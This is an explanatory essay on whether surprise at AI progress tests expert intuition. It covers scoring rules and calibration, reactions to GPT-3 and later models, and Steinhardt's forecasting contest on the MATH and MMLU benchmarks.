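# Surprise at AI progress as a test of expert intuition

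## What it means to test an expert's intuition about AI

AI researchers and technology forecasters have often misjudged what the next AI systems would be able to do. In 2020, OpenAI's text-writing program GPT-3 surprised many of them. At other times, specialists have announced machines that took decades to arrive. Published reactions, dated forecasts and survey answers record these errors, so researchers can use them to examine how far an expert's intuition about AI deserves trust.

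Expert intuition is a judgment that a specialist reaches from experience, without an explicit model or calculation. Much of the debate about advanced AI rests on it. One person argues that AI systems will come to do most human work, or will endanger humanity. Another can find no flaw in the reasoning but still rejects it because the conclusion seems incredible. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the second person judges what is credible, and one way to check is to see whether past AI progress surprised them.

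### Rejecting an argument for its conclusion

Philosophers call this move a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore. Suppose an argument has the form "A; if A then B; therefore B". Someone who is surer that B is false than that A is true can keep the second premise and reverse the argument: "if A then B; not B; therefore not A". Both versions are valid, so logic alone can't settle which one to accept. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, traces the choice to prior probabilities, meaning how likely a person thought the claims were before hearing the argument.

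Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that all of an argument's premises are true but, considering the conclusion separately, gives it a 1% chance. If the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises taken together, so the two estimates are inconsistent. The listener can lower the first to 1%, raise the second to 60%, or settle somewhere in between. The sensible adjustment depends on which estimate had better grounds.

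In a 1939 lecture, Moore held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external objects exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore*, he meant to prove that there are external things, and it is a mistake to read him as trying to refute scepticism about knowledge, as people often do. He denied ever having implied that so simple a proof could show that anyone knows for certain that external things exist. The example still explains the appeal of the shift, because hardly any philosophical premise is as secure as the sight of one's own hand.

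A claim about the future of AI is much less certain than the claim that one is looking at one's own hand in good light. Gwern's essay raises the general difficulty of knowing whether a conclusion really is absurd, and warns that the Moorean shift can license fanaticism, since a believer in anything can use it to reject any evidence.

People often dismiss AI risk because it sounds absurd. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists among the standard objections that the risk is "fantastical and 'weird', and thus implausible". Another post, *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, tries to make the strongest case for this objection ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). It argues that human consumption has grown for some 12,000 years through every sort of disaster, that clever theories have often failed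 in ways nobody foresaw, and that people who warn of catastrophe have something to gain from being believed. The post treats these considerations as strong but not decisive. It proposes checking how such gut reactions did in the past, and guesses that they did rather well and that the exceptions would be instructive. One reply argues that a sense of the ridiculous helps in deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but should mostly give way once a person has examined the detailed arguments. That seems right if the details can be settled, but otherwise people go back to what they find believable, which makes the historical check worth doing.

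### Where experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and his colleague Gary Klein for studying professionals who made good snap decisions. They set out to write about their disagreement and found little of it. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describes skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a stored pattern that supplies the answer. Intuition therefore deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain cues that go with the outcome, and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

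Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They see many sick infants and soon learn which ones were ill. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular incidents with them. Several of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

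A trader who picks individual stocks can learn much less from experience, because if public information did predict a stock's rise, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class because specialists in Philip Tetlock's long study of expert predictions did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They add that this result was not obvious when Tetlock began. He had to score forecasts to find out whether world politics was regular enough to learn. A record of scored forecasts about AI could show whether AI progress is.

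Practice can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, and who checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands. The hunches came true because he was spreading the disease. He must have thought himself a superb diagnostician, which is why Kahneman and Klein refuse to take confidence as evidence that an intuition is right. People tend to feel confident when the pieces of a story fit together, which can happen even when the evidence is weak.

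### The systems in question

Most of the recent surprises concern language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It writes by repeatedly choosing a fragment and adding it to the text. The model contains a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers find these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand. They run the model over huge quantities of text and repeatedly make slight adjustments to the parameters so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further rounds of training then reward useful answers or correct solutions.

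Scale refers to the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Developers have repeatedly made models more capable by increasing all three, without fundamentally changing their methods.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems on which forecasters have bet. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be clearly right or wrong, though a high score need not mean equal competence outside the test. A frontier system is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. GPT-3 was a frontier system in 2020 but stopped being one long ago, so an intuition about "frontier systems" may be based on systems that no longer qualify.

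### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is easier to test if it gives a number, such as a 70% chance of rain, because "it will probably rain" is hard to prove wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score that most forecasting contests still use in some form. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability given to the event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. This version, now the usual one, runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

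Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, used ten real forecasts as an illustration. It rained on three of the occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% every time. On today's scale, where lower is better, that forecast scores 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, an average of 0.21. The actual forecasts averaged about 0.095, less than half that. The comparison with the constant 30% forecast matters more than the score, because a good score on easy questions may show no skill.

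The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The logarithmic score is proper too. Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, credits it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and defines it as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The unit is the bit, and *scoring rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that the score sometimes goes by the name "surprisal". Rain after a forecast of 50% is one bit of surprise. After 80% it is about 0.3 bits, after 5% about 4.3, and after 1% about 6.6. If the forecast was 0% the surprise is infinite, whereas the Brier score for the same blunder stops at 1. The logarithmic score is therefore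 the harsher judge of anyone who says "never". (Language models learn by it: the quantity that developers push down in the main phase of training is, up to the choice of logarithm, the model's average surprise at the next fragment of text.)

Many questions about AI ask for a number, such as a benchmark score, so a forecast assigns probabilities to a range of values. Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be above or below 20°C, which makes 20°C the median. Their 90% credible interval is 14 to 25°C, meaning they see a 90% chance that the temperature will fall in that range, a 5% chance that it will be lower, and a 5% chance that it will be higher. If the highest temperature is 25°C, the result is at the 95th percentile of the forecast. The forecaster gave a 5% chance to a temperature at least that high, which corresponds to 4.3 bits of surprise.

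Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that they can give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. But Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 12.8 million rain forecasts and found that those of the US National Weather Service tended to be too low. Three days ahead in the warm half of the year, the average forecast was 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. An institution's forecasts can therefore be biased in one direction even when it gets daily feedback. Good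 calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, since someone who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated without giving any specific information about tomorrow.

### How much one surprise can show

A calibrated forecaster should sometimes be surprised. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and if they never do, the forecaster has been too cautious. Over twenty independent questions, each with a 5% chance of a result above the forecaster's interval, there is a 64% chance of at least one such result, about a 7.5% chance of three or more, and a less than 2% chance of four or more. So one such result is only weak evidence about the forecaster's judgment, and four are much stronger evidence.

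That calculation relies heavily on the assumption that the forecasts are independent. Bickel and colleagues point out that their test treats rain forecasts as independent when they are not, and that allowing for the dependence would widen the range of results consistent with good calibration. The problem is worse for forecasts about AI. If an improvement in one training method makes scores jump on four benchmarks in the same year, a forecaster who missed all four jumps may have made only one mistake.

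The direction of an expert's surprises matters as well as their number. Carlsmith, a philosopher writing in 2023, draws on the rule of probability that a person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance cannot consistently think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later reach 2%, because that possibility alone would pull the average above 1%. By the same reasoning, the chance that it will ever reach 10% can be no more than 10%. Such a person's estimate would usually drift slowly towards zero, with an occasional jump upwards. Repeated jumps in the same direction suggest that the original belief was a poor estimate.

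Carlsmith raises this because of his own experience. He knew that language models were improving quickly and expected this to continue, but some part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new models. His written forecast might still have scored well. A surprised reaction is different evidence from a missed forecast, and it is closer to intuition as defined above, since a forecaster may have reached a written probability by drawing a trend line. However, reactions seldom come with a probability stated beforehand, and people who saw what they expected have little reason to write about it.

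### Four kinds of judgment

"Experts were wrong about AI" can refer to quite different mistakes. An expert may predict *how soon* something will happen, such as the year machines will outperform people at every task, and that forecast may take decades to score in full. An expert may predict *how high a score* the best system will reach on a named benchmark by a named date, which can be checked conclusively on that date. An expert may claim that there is something *a kind of system can never do*, such as that no program trained only to predict text will learn arithmetic. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, but it can't be proved by waiting. An expert may also predict *AI's effect on the world*, including employment, science or human safety, where results come slowly and have many causes besides AI.

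Skill at one of these does not necessarily carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in the professions. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict ordinary rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI, but an AI researcher can similarly be right about next year's benchmark scores and wrong about the economic effects of that progress, or the reverse.

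This makes it harder to use past surprises as an argument against a Moorean shift. The conclusions people find incredible are mostly about effects in the world, while the forecasts that are easiest to score are about benchmarks. In a closely analogous example from Kahneman and Klein, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced.

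## How researchers reacted to GPT-3 and later models

Before language models, the usual example of a surprise in AI was the board game Go. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a machine might beat a top professional on equal terms in about ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he was judging from games AlphaGo had played five months earlier, and it had improved since.

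The estimate of ten years also fit the recent trend, in which Go programs gained roughly one rank a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended that trend in 2014 and arrived at about the same figure. Both the intuitive estimate and the extrapolation were wrong because DeepMind took a new approach. It trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, and it used far more computing power than earlier Go programmers had.

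### What GPT-3 could do

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model. Its design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had 1.5 billion. The novelty was how little preparation GPT-3 needed for a new task. Developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task, often thousands of them. OpenAI's researchers left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and gave it a text to continue, made up of some solved examples followed by a new question. They called this few-shot learning.

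Arithmetic gave some of the most striking results. The researchers devised ten kinds of problem, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and gave them to eight models of different sizes. Only an exactly correct answer counted. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all got less than 20% of the two-digit additions right. The two largest did much better:

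| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
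| Three one-digit numbers, with brackets | under 10% | 21.3% |

OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show how abruptly the ability appeared.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems in two common formats. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed the same sums written in other ways, for instance in a list of calories, but it is hard to believe that stray lists account for a score of 80%. The researchers also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was calculating. That evidence is weaker, since a program that had memorised only the one-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. GPT-3 can't have been doing only that, though, because it got all the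 two-digit additions right, and many of them need carrying.

Other results were uneven in ways that would have been hard to guess. GPT-3 could recover a word with a stray character inserted between all its letters 67% of the time, but a word spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time. Such tasks are hard partly because the model processes text in fragments, often whole words, rather than letter by letter. It scored 65% on analogy questions from an old US college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant. About 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

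### Two readings of one paper

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3's release, Gwern recalls having expected a model of around 100 billion parameters. Gwern had thought that the gains from size were already shrinking, so it might be hard to justify going beyond that point. OpenAI's own scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, implied that the gains would continue. GPT-3 was nearly twice as large as Gwern had expected, and its error was still falling much as the laws predicted.

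Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that AI researchers have no coherent account of how progress happens and "do not learn from any falsified predictions", so their comments on AI risk are meaningless. Gwern also complains that GPT-3's release attracted remarkably little interest from researchers, but those who had expected the result would also have had little to say about it. Gwern made a wrong forecast too, calling it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Within three years the largest technology companies were racing to build bigger language models.

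The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) read the paper the week it came out and found it annoying, calling GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what size could do, but everyone knew that by 2020. The benchmark scores weren't especially good, and in one of the paper's graphs performance hardly rose after the first solved example, which is odd if the model is learning from the examples. The arithmetic tests puzzled nostalgebraist most, because the researchers had put 50 solved problems in front of each question, and a person who can add doesn't need that many to see that the task is addition. One experiment did seem remarkable to nostalgebraist. Given the definition of an invented word, GPT-3 could use it in a plausible sentence, a task familiar from research on children, though OpenAI had tried this with only a handful of words.

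A commenter called dxu then asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted, from experience, about a model with 175 billion parameters. If the answer was nothing clear, dxu wrote, the review was just hindsight bias. Nostalgebraist replied that existing trends implied better text prediction and better benchmark scores, with fine-tuned models still ahead, and that the paper showed this. But dxu thought this was trivial, and argued that the paper seemed unsurprising because its reviewer "largely had no concrete predictions to begin with".

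The logarithmic score shows why dxu's point matters. Before seeing the results, a reader might have divided the possible scores on three-digit addition into ten equal bands and thought each equally likely. That reader would lose 3.3 bits whatever the result, and no result would feel astonishing. Someone who had put 60% on the right band would lose only 0.7 bits, and someone who had put 1% on it would lose 6.6. Since the first reader avoids shock without ever forecasting well, a lack of felt surprise is poor evidence of foresight unless the person had committed to a specific prediction.

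Still, dxu was a little unfair. The expectation that fine-tuned models would stay ahead was testable, and it held on most tasks. On arithmetic, nostalgebraist also had a definite view: there was little reason to expect strong abstract reasoning from a program built for language, and some reason to suspect a subtle kind of memorisation. Faced with a score of 80%, nostalgebraist could either give up that view or doubt the measurement, and chose to doubt the measurement, for reasons that were respectable at the time. This was a small Moorean shift, which later models put to the test.

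### A sceptic's forecast

The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, later set out what bigger models would and wouldn't do. The post breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering a model's prediction error by spending more on computing and data.
2. The error may go on falling until only the real unpredictability of text is left.
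3. A program that predicted text that well would need a large share of human abilities. To continue a textbook on advanced mathematics properly, for example, it would have to know the mathematics.
4. Each affordable increase in size makes the model noticeably more intelligent.

The blogger accepted the first three steps but disputed the fourth. Developers will soon reach the next real gain in intelligence if it takes ten times more computing power, but they will never reach it if it takes a hundred tenfold increases.

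Enthusiasts supported the fourth step by pointing out that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. To nost this was much less plain. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most benchmarks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 knew far more than the test brought out, or all that extra size had bought very little, and "no one knows" which. By the time the post appeared, the blogger had withdrawn that remark, having learned of a paper from March 2021 with a better method for finding out what such models know. (It's rare for a forecaster to leave the mistake standing with the correction beside it.)

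The forecast was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would take over the routine language work that one could almost imagine GPT-3 doing, but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and "little [would] come of it".

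The post was right about the impact, but the rest of its forecast failed, most clearly in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 people were complaining that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The blogger could fairly answer that the post was about size. Since 2021 developers have also rewarded models for correct solutions and let them reason at length before answering, so it is unclear from these results what size alone would have achieved. But the post made its forecast about "the larger language models of the future", and a reader who relied on it would have been badly wrong about what those models could do.

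### What the wider field believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a broader group than the people who write long posts about new papers, who are not typical of their profession. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

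One statement in the survey was that existing techniques, scaled up with whatever data and computing power could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they had guessed that 47% would. This was the largest gap for any statement in the survey.

The statement was so strong that a researcher could expect a great deal from scale and still reject it, if they thought some important problem would need a new idea. So not all of the other 83% were about to be surprised. Other answers give a better idea of what respondents expected. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammatical trees. Just over half said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited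 systems of 2030 would draw clearly on specific findings from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. This last result surprised Michael and colleagues, since the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't do this. The prediction could still come true, but developers have so far built frontier systems without grammatical trees.

Most respondents to the same survey took AI in general seriously. 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, a term deliberately left undefined, and 73% thought that automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

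The gap between 17% and 47% is a reason to be cautious about claims of what "the experts" thought. The respondents worked in the field, went to its conferences and read its arguments online, yet they overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale by thirty points. Those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion gave a distorted picture. Their own sample leaned towards Twitter users and researchers in the United States (58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association). It may therefore be distorted as well, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

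### "It will never learn this"

Some researchers went further than doubting scale and named specific things that language models could not do. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and got nonsense back. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI published GPT-3's arithmetic scores at almost the same time. A correct sum doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main thesis, that a program can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because one can hold that GPT-3 produces the right digits without knowing what a number is. By the same reasoning, GPT-2's wrong answers didn't support the thesis.

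Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a better-known example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March, and both could answer questions about this correctly. By then LeCun's remark was itself available as text, but the models could also handle variations with other objects and furniture. He was probably right that people seldom write down anything so obvious, but they do write many stories in which someone bumps a table and the coffee spills. A program can better predict how such stories continue if it has learned the regularity behind them.

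LeCun's broader complaint, that AI lacks an ordinary person's practical grasp of the physical world, has lasted longer. Handling physical objects is much harder than answering questions about them. In November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

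Another lasting limit concerns learning. Patel has argued since about mid-2025 that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at real jobs. He still holds that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Unlike LeCun's example, Patel's claim is about present systems, and he doesn't infer from it that their successors will lack these abilities too.

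### Changes of mind

Several well-known figures have said publicly that their intuitions were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer. He soon gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. One reason was that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a sign of real understanding. Another was that identical copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains can't do. The second reason had been available to him for decades, but he didn't take it seriously until 2023.

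Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or a couple of decades. ChatGPT's command of language had prompted him to reconsider, while LeCun saw the same models and did not change his mind. Bengio also wrote that year that it is hard for a researcher to accept that his life's work might do harm, and suggested that this had kept him from facing the question earlier. If so, his expert sense of what was plausible had partly reflected what he wanted to be true.

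The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* in June 2022 about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. One was about the second time that someone transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, and GPT-3 replied that this had happened in October 2016. Hofstadter judged it clueless about its own cluelessness. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, he said, and "that just shows that I'm naive". Of all these confessions, his is the most useful for judging expert intuition, because he identified the technical belief that had misled him. (Even so, it may not have been entirely wrong. When a language model writes, each fragment it produces becomes part of its next input, which is a loop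 of a sort.)

Patel also changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is an analogy with mathematics. AI does best at mathematics that rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and where a machine can check the result. Patel thinks most AI research is like that. He also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of its own use of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel mostly accepts this, but replies that AI companies need new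 theory less than mathematicians do. Readers can dispute that reply, which they couldn't do if he had only reported feeling shocked.

Others had a similar reaction to Patel's. Six days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. Erdil was more doubtful. In a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at the end of the month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

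### What stories of surprise can prove

People don't reliably remember what they expected. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A researcher who says that GPT-3 was no surprise may therefore be sincere but wrong. Taken alone, this hindsight bias probably makes the published reactions understate how often experts misjudged AI.

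Selection in who writes about a model works in the other direction. Suppose that 1,000 perfectly calibrated researchers each gave a 5% chance to a different event, and that a new model surprises 50 of them by making their event happen. If half of the surprised researchers write a post about the model and one in fifty of the others do, there will be 25 posts from researchers who were surprised and 19 from researchers who weren't. More than half the posts will report surprise, even though only 5% of the researchers were surprised and all of them were well calibrated.

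News reports can also misstate how forecasts have changed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", corrected several newspapers about how far its views had moved. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the mode, so this comparison could make forecasters seem more cautious even if their forecast hadn't changed. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

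Regular forecasts help because people publish them even when nothing startling has happened. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) opens by reporting that its forecasters' timelines had hardly changed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, among forecasters who already expected fast progress, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate.

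One correct answer about a moved table was still enough to refute LeCun's "never", however many other researchers had kept quiet, and Hofstadter's account reveals an assumption that other people can check for in their own thinking. But stories like these can't show how often experts' intuitions are wrong, because nobody has counted the experts who expected the result, or the times they expected something that failed to happen. Measuring that requires forecasts recorded in advance. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. His article included numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He checked them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and found that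 they had been too low.

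## The forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, launched a contest with cash prizes for predicting the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. He had helped create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so the contest also tested his own sense of their difficulty. In the first year, scores on both rose much faster than the forecasters expected, and the forecasters had expected more progress than Steinhardt did.

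### The two tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours. A program must produce the exact final answer without being given options, and only that answer is graded.

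To see how people would do, the researchers gave 20 random problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. A student who had reached the US olympiad several times got 18, and so did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who made only small arithmetic errors. These scores are rough, because someone who could solve half of all the problems could easily get anything from 6 to 14 right out of 20.

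MMLU is broader than MATH, and its questions are multiple-choice. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, largely from practice exams. One law question is whether an encyclopaedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "No salesmen" sign and drives over an explosive charge that the householder has buried in the driveway. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on each exam where they could find it and an educated guess where they couldn't. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions did no better than guessing.

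### A model with 10^35 parameters

In early 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and some extra mathematical training. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger but without that training, got 5.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to reach 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics. Their smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, had scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger had scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases and a model with about 10^35 parameters, which the researchers called impractical. They concluded that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future" and that the field would need new algorithms.

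This was a calculation rather than an intuition, but it relied on a judgment that people would keep training and questioning models in much the same way, and the same paper contained a hint that they might not. When GPT-2 wrote out a solution before giving its answer, its score fell to 5.3%, apparently because an early mistake made the rest of the solution wrong. But the researchers suggested that writing out the steps might help once models became more reliable.

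### The first year's results

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting accurately. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four target dates, 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each date. A score counted only if the company reported it publicly and had not trained the model on the test questions, but the model itself could be unreleased.

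The other two benchmarks involved vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what people are doing with objects in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a program classifies small pictures correctly after an opponent has slightly changed the pixels to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
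| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, and the two vision results fell inside. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of them about 5% of the time. But they weren't independent, because both misses came from progress in language models. The dozens of forecasters also didn't provide dozens of separate tests, since they had all seen the same early scores. Only robustness to tampering improved more slowly than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was lagging behind capability.

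The contest's MMLU forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, but DeepMind's model Gopher had already scored 60% by December 2021. *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced Gopher that month, printed the two figures side by side. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* made the same comparison in March 2022 for Chinchilla, the model that set the record in the table. Chinchilla beat both the 2022 forecast and the June 2023 forecast of 63.4%.

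### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model described by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, close to the 10% or so that the 2021 trend line implies for a model of that size. The comparison is rough, because PaLM saw only four worked examples in its prompt, while the 2021 models had trained on thousands of MATH problems. Still, increasing model size had raised scores about as little as Hendrycks and colleagues expected.

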